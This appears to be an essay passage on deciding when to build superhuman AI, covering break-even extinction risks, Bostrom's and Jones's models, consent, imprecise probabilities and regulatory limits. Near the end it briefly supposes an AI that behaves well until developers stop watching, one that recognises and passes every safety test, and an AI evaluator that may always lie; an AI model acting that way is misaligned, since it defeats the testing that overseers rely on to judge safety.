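Let *p* be the risk of catastrophe from building superhuman AI this year, and *q* the risk from building it next year, after more safety work. Waiting costs a share *c* of everything at stake, because people die in the meantime and other disasters could strike. If success this year is worth 1, building now is worth 1 − *p* on average, and building next year is worth (1 − *c*)(1 − *q*). Waiting is better when

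(1 − *c*)(1 − *q*) > 1 − *p*

which rearranges to *p* − *q* > *c*(1 − *q*). When *q* is small, 1 − *q* is close to 1, so the rule is roughly to wait when *p* − *q* exceeds *c*. At a *q* of 30 per cent, the rough version demands a reduction about 40 per cent larger than necessary.

If a year of safety work removes a fraction *g* of the risk, then *p* − *q* = *g* × *p*. The break-even risk, at which building now and waiting a year are equally good, is then about *c*/*g*.

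One way to estimate *c* is to count deaths. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) gives a figure of 170,000 deaths a day. That is 62 million a year, or 0.78 per cent of the world's eight billion people. *c* equals this share if superhuman AI would have saved all of them and only people alive today count. Someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival would instead use the yearly chance of extinction from other causes, assuming AI would remove it. The next table uses exact break-even values.

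| Cost of a year's delay | *c* | Break-even if a year's work cuts the risk by 10% | Break-even if it cuts the risk by 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person in 40 dies, as in Bostrom's model | 2.5% | 20% | 4.9% |
| 62 million people die | 0.78% | 7.3% | 1.5% |
| Other extinction risks, if they total one in 1,000 a year | 0.1% | 1% | 0.2% |
| Extinction by asteroid alone | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 50 million |

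Only the last row gives a break-even below one in a million. At a risk of one in a million, a year of work that cuts the risk by a tenth prevents 800 deaths on average. A regulator who insists on waiting whenever the risk is above one in a million is treating a year's delay as no worse than about 800 deaths.

Counting future generations makes this year's deaths a smaller share of what is at stake. If 10¹⁶ people could live in future, an estimate Bostrom has made elsewhere, 62 million deaths are about six billionths of the total. But other extinction risks threaten those future people too, so the third row applies. Someone who cares about future generations can defend a limit of one in a million this way only if all other extinction risks together are below about one in ten million a year.

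### Longer lives and faster growth

Bostrom first compares building superhuman AI immediately with never building it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it, and about 1,400 with it, because they would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Building increases life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, where *x* is the chance that everyone dies, so the cut-off is 97 per cent. If AI added only 20 years, the cut-off would be 33 per cent.

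When people can also wait, Bostrom's formula tells them to build once the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after success, and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. With his death rates and a 10 per cent yearly reduction in risk, they should build at about 19 per cent. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, that means waiting about nine years.

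Bostrom assumes that one person in 40 dies each year before success, which makes delay look more harmful than it is. That would mean 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the total implied by his own figure of 170,000 a day. The model gives everyone the same chance of dying each year, whereas real deaths are concentrated among the old. With the actual rate, people should build at about 6 per cent. Bostrom deliberately leaves out future generations, and says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

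In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks what single, immediate risk of extinction people should accept if AI raises economic growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year. The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion. When the coefficient is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction, and when it is above 1, satisfaction has an upper limit.

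| Coefficient of risk aversion | Acceptable risk for 10% growth | For immediate infinite consumption | For 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With a coefficient of 3, even infinite wealth isn't worth a 3 per cent risk of extinction. Longer lives justify much more risk because their value doesn't fade as people get richer. Jones's lowest figure is still 19,000 times a one-in-a-million risk, but in his model the acceptable risk shrinks towards zero if people care about the distant future almost as much as the present and AI doesn't lengthen lives. If AI instead halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90 per cent.

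A small change in the risk can also reverse the advice. In a simpler model, Jones values a year of life at six times a year's consumption. A 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction is then equivalent to losing 6 per cent of consumption, less than the 10 per cent that AI adds. With a coefficient of 1, people should continue using AI for 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. At a 2 per cent risk, the equivalent loss is 12 per cent, and they should stop at once. Jones says he made up both risk figures, and nobody can estimate the risk accurately enough to choose between them.

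### Who consents to the gamble

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the mathematician Olle Häggström rejects the idea that a good enough average outcome justifies the risk. He imagines a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping a rising bridge, with a 1 per cent chance of killing you and your family. You would refuse. AI companies are taking a gamble with far larger stakes, without asking the people whose lives they risk.

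Even a one-in-a-million risk of human extinction means 8,000 expected deaths, which Häggström calls "an awful lot of corpses". He takes that figure seriously but doesn't think it settles the matter, because philosophers still disagree about whether to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses. He won't state his own limit, but says it is far below the current risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages.

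The computer scientist Scott Aaronson says he would not halt AI development for an extinction risk below 2 per cent, a threshold he calls his "Faust parameter". Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. At 2 per cent per release, extinction is more likely than not after 35 releases. To keep the total risk to 2 per cent, each release would have to carry a risk below about 0.06 per cent.

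In *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom, Häggström considers informed consent, which doctors need before they operate. If every person could veto a project, nobody could build anything that affects the whole world, so he asks for democratic consent instead and suggests the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. He thinks most people would refuse a 1,000-year life if it came with even a 1 per cent risk of extinction, though he cites no survey.

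A majority could still impose the risk on a minority that rejects it. A vote to wait would also harm some people, because the old, the sick and the poor, as Bostrom points out, have the most to gain from building sooner. Häggström could reply that waiting leaves those people in a danger they already face, while building puts everyone in a new one. Voters could make an informed choice only if they knew roughly how large the risk was, so they would need a number, or at least a range.

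### When people don't have a single probability

Suppose the risk of building now is between 0.1 and 30 per cent. That range covers the median superforecaster's 0.38 per cent and the 10 to 20 per cent that Hinton gave for the next 30 years, according to The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*. The break-even of 7.3 per cent falls inside the range, so we can no longer decide whether to wait by comparing the risk with the break-even.

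One response is to average over the range. In one version of his model, Bostrom treats seven risk levels between 1 and 99 per cent as equally likely, which makes the overall risk 50 per cent. But there are several ways to spread probability evenly over a range. If every percentage between 0.1 and 30 is as likely as any other, the average is 15 per cent. If, over the same range, the risk is as likely to lie between 0.1 and 1 per cent as between 1 and 10 per cent, the average is 5.2 per cent. A government with a break-even risk of 7.3 per cent would wait in the first case and build in the second, though it has no evidence for preferring either method.

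The main evidence that people don't always think in single probabilities comes from an experiment described by Daniel Ellsberg in 1961. An urn contains 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. People choose between pairs of bets that pay the same prize:

1. They can bet on red or on blue. Many choose red.
2. They can bet on "red or yellow" or on "blue or yellow". Many of the same people choose "blue or yellow".

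No single set of probabilities fits both choices. Someone who prefers red to blue must think red more likely, and so must also think "red or yellow" more likely than "blue or yellow", since yellow appears in both. People seem to prefer bets with known odds, which are 30 in 90 for red and 60 in 90 for "blue or yellow". Knight would have called these bets cases of risk and the others cases of uncertainty.

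The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) notes that some experiments find this pattern less often than people assume. The pattern may also arise because people suspect that the experimenter has rigged the urn, which would give them good reason to avoid bets on the unknown colours.

Imprecise probability represents such a person's beliefs with a set of probabilities instead of one. Across the set, the chance of red is always one in three, while the chance of blue ranges from zero to two in three. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* compares the set to a committee in which each member has a definite opinion that fits the evidence. Some philosophers use the same approach for a group whose members disagree, which makes it a natural way to describe deep uncertainty about AI.

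Like Lohn's Belief and Plausibility, a set of probabilities distinguishes ignorance from knowledge. For a coin that has landed heads half the time in 100 tosses, the chance of heads is 50 per cent, whereas for an unknown coin it is anything from 0 to 100 per cent. John Maynard Keynes argued as early as 1921 that some probabilities cannot be given a numerical value, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*.

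### Four ways to decide

People still have to act when they know only a range for the probability. The philosopher Seamus Bradley gives the example of flood defences, which engineers must design before they know how often floods will come.

Suppose a government has three options for superhuman AI. It could let companies build it now, for a value of 100 if it succeeds and zero if it ends in catastrophe. It could make them wait ten years, which halves the risk but loses 8 per cent of the value, roughly a decade of deaths. Or it could permit only specialised systems, such as those that predict how proteins fold, which are assumed to carry no risk of catastrophe and deliver 80 per cent of the benefits. The last column shows each option's largest regret, meaning the most it can fall short of the best option for the same level of risk.

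| Option | Value at 0.1% risk | Value at 30% risk | Best option when the risk is | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 99.9 | 70 | Below 14.8% | 10 |
| Wait ten years | 92 | 78.2 | 14.8% to 26.1% | 7.9 |
| Specialised AI only | 80 | 80 | Above 26.1% | 19.9 |

A government that judges each option by its worst value in the range would choose specialised AI, because 80 is the highest of the three worst values. The same rule explains Ellsberg's choices. At worst, a bet on blue has no chance of winning, so the rule favours red. A bet on "red or yellow" wins at worst one time in three, so the rule favours "blue or yellow".

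One drawback of the rule is that the government would make the same choice even if only one eccentric adviser believed the 30 per cent figure. The rule also requires a worst value for every option. If specialised AI might deliver only half the benefits, its worst value is 50, and the government should wait instead. Applying the rule to AI but not to the alternatives would make caution look better than it is.

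A more permissive rule, associated with the philosopher Isaac Levi, allows any option that is best for at least one probability in the range. All three options pass, so the rule doesn't help the government choose among them. It excludes only choices that nobody on the committee would make, such as a ten-year delay without any safety work.

The government could also weight the two ends of the range, a method that economists attribute to Leonid Hurwicz. If it gives the bad end less than 49 per cent of the weight, it should build now. Between 49 and 87 per cent it should wait, and above 87 per cent it should permit only specialised AI. In this example, weighting the ends equally is the same as estimating the risk at 15 per cent. The method therefore returns to a single probability, which depends on the government's caution as well as the evidence.

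Waiting has the smallest maximum regret, because it never falls more than 7.9 short of the best option. It is also never the worst choice at either end of the range. Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, has a similar aim. Analysts start with a proposed plan instead of a forecast. They test it by computer under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, find the conditions in which it does badly, and change it to cope with them. Water planners have used the method because they can't predict rainfall or demand decades ahead.

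In the AI example, whether waiting is worthwhile depends on how much the extra time improves safety. At a 30 per cent risk, a delay that removes less than about a fifth of the risk is worse than building immediately. The government could then add a review after three years and switch to specialised AI if the research has stalled. Bostrom's model with safety tests leads to a similar conclusion, that people should decide in advance how test results will change the launch date instead of fixing it.

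Robust decision making still requires judgement about what counts as doing badly. Waiting passes across the whole range if the government wants a value of at least 75, but only specialised AI passes if it wants at least 79. Analysts can also leave out the most important condition, as Rasmussen's team might have missed accident sequences. For example, a plan can look robust because nobody thought to include an AI that behaves well until its developers stop watching.

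### What a limit means for a range

A limit of one in a million is below the whole range from 0.1 to 30 per cent, so the system fails whichever value the regulator uses. But about a tenth of the participants in the 2022 tournament gave estimates of about one in a million or lower. If the regulator includes a few of the lowest estimates, the range might run from one in ten million to 30 per cent, and the rules would lead to different decisions.

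If the top of the range must be below the limit, developers would have to lower that top value 300,000-fold. The limit then works as a prohibition until people know much more, as it does when a regulator applies it to Plausibility. Disagreement alone can also stop a project, whether or not the pessimists have good arguments.

If a system passes whenever one value in its range is below the limit, the limit doesn't constrain developers, because they can nearly always find one optimistic assessor. Taking a weighted average of the two ends of the range restores the constraint, since the system then passes only if the regulator gives the 30 per cent end less than about one part in 330,000 of the weight. Hardly anyone who took that end seriously would give it so little.

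In robust decision making, analysts test whether the system meets the limit under each set of assumptions. Suppose a developer has two barriers, each of which fails one time in 1,000. If the barriers are independent, both fail one time in a million. If nobody knows how they are related, the chance of a joint failure could be anything from zero to one in 1,000. The regulator learns that the system meets the limit only if the barriers almost never share a cause of failure, and can tell the developer to investigate whether they do. This gives a less definite answer than the other uses of a limit, but it shows which evidence is missing.

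### Objections to ranges

A range may be as hard to justify as the single number it replaces. Someone who can't justify 10 per cent probably can't justify a range of exactly 0.1 to 30 per cent either. In the government's example, lowering the top of the range from 30 to 26 per cent changes the worst-value choice from specialised AI to waiting. Elga, in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, notes a suggestion that the range should have vague boundaries. Vague boundaries are more honest, but a regulator can't compare them with a limit.

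The objection is weaker when the ends of the range come from evidence, as they do for Ellsberg's urn and the two barriers. For AI, they depend mainly on whose opinions the analyst includes. Adding Yampolskiy's 99 per cent estimate would make the worst value of building now 1. But single probabilities are no less arbitrary here, as the averages of 15 and 5.2 per cent showed.

Critics also say that ranges lead to paralysis, because a person with several acceptable options has no reason to choose one over another. Defenders reply that someone who doesn't know enough really is in that position, and that they can still pick any acceptable option.

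The trouble is worse when people make several decisions in a row. Elga's example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells it, involves two bets on a coin that might be biased in either direction. The first bet loses £10 on heads and wins £15 on tails, and the second does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a £5 gain. But refusing the first is best if heads is likely, and refusing the second is best if heads is unlikely, so the permissive rule allows people to refuse both and give up the £5.

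A government could make the same mistake with AI. It might impose a ten-year delay, which is best only if the risk is fairly high, and later cancel the safety research that justified the delay, even though canceling it is best only if the risk is very low. The government can avoid this by judging the whole plan at once, since a long delay without research is not the best plan at any level of risk. Elga concluded that beliefs should always be single probabilities, though he has since accepted that some rules for ranges do exclude refusing both bets.

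The oddest objection to using ranges is that evidence can widen them. The philosopher Roger White made the point with a coin, but it also applies to using one AI system to assess another. Suppose a regulator puts the chance that a new system is dangerous at exactly 10 per cent, then asks an older system that knows the answer. The older system either always tells the truth or always states the opposite, and the regulator has no idea which. If it replies "safe", the chance of danger is zero if it is truthful and 100 per cent if it is lying. The regulator's estimate has widened from exactly 10 per cent to anything from zero to 100 per cent, and a reply of "dangerous" would have had the same effect.

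Defenders don't see this as a flaw in the reasoning, because each member of the imaginary committee has drawn the right conclusion from the reply. But a regulator who applies a limit to the top of the range would have been better off not asking, since the reply raised its worst case from 10 per cent to 100. This problem goes away if the regulator has good reason to think the older system is truthful at least half the time, because a reply of "safe" then can't raise the top of the range above 10 per cent.

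If a regulator's range for the chance that a system is dangerous runs from 0 to 100 per cent, no test result can narrow it, because evidence can't move a probability of exactly 0 or 100 per cent. Philosophers call this belief inertia. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that it isn't a problem for a large class of ranges, whereas Vallinder thinks the problem is quite general.

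If the range for the probability that a system is dangerous stops just short of 100 per cent, clean tests can lower its upper end. Suppose a dangerous system fails 30 per cent of tests and a safe one never fails. After 30 clean tests, an upper end of 90 per cent falls to 0.02 per cent, and one of 99.9 per cent falls to 2.2 per cent. But this assumes that a dangerous system fails some tests. If the regulator can't rule out a dangerous system that recognises tests and passes them all, an upper end of 90 per cent stays at 90 per cent, however many clean results the developer collects.
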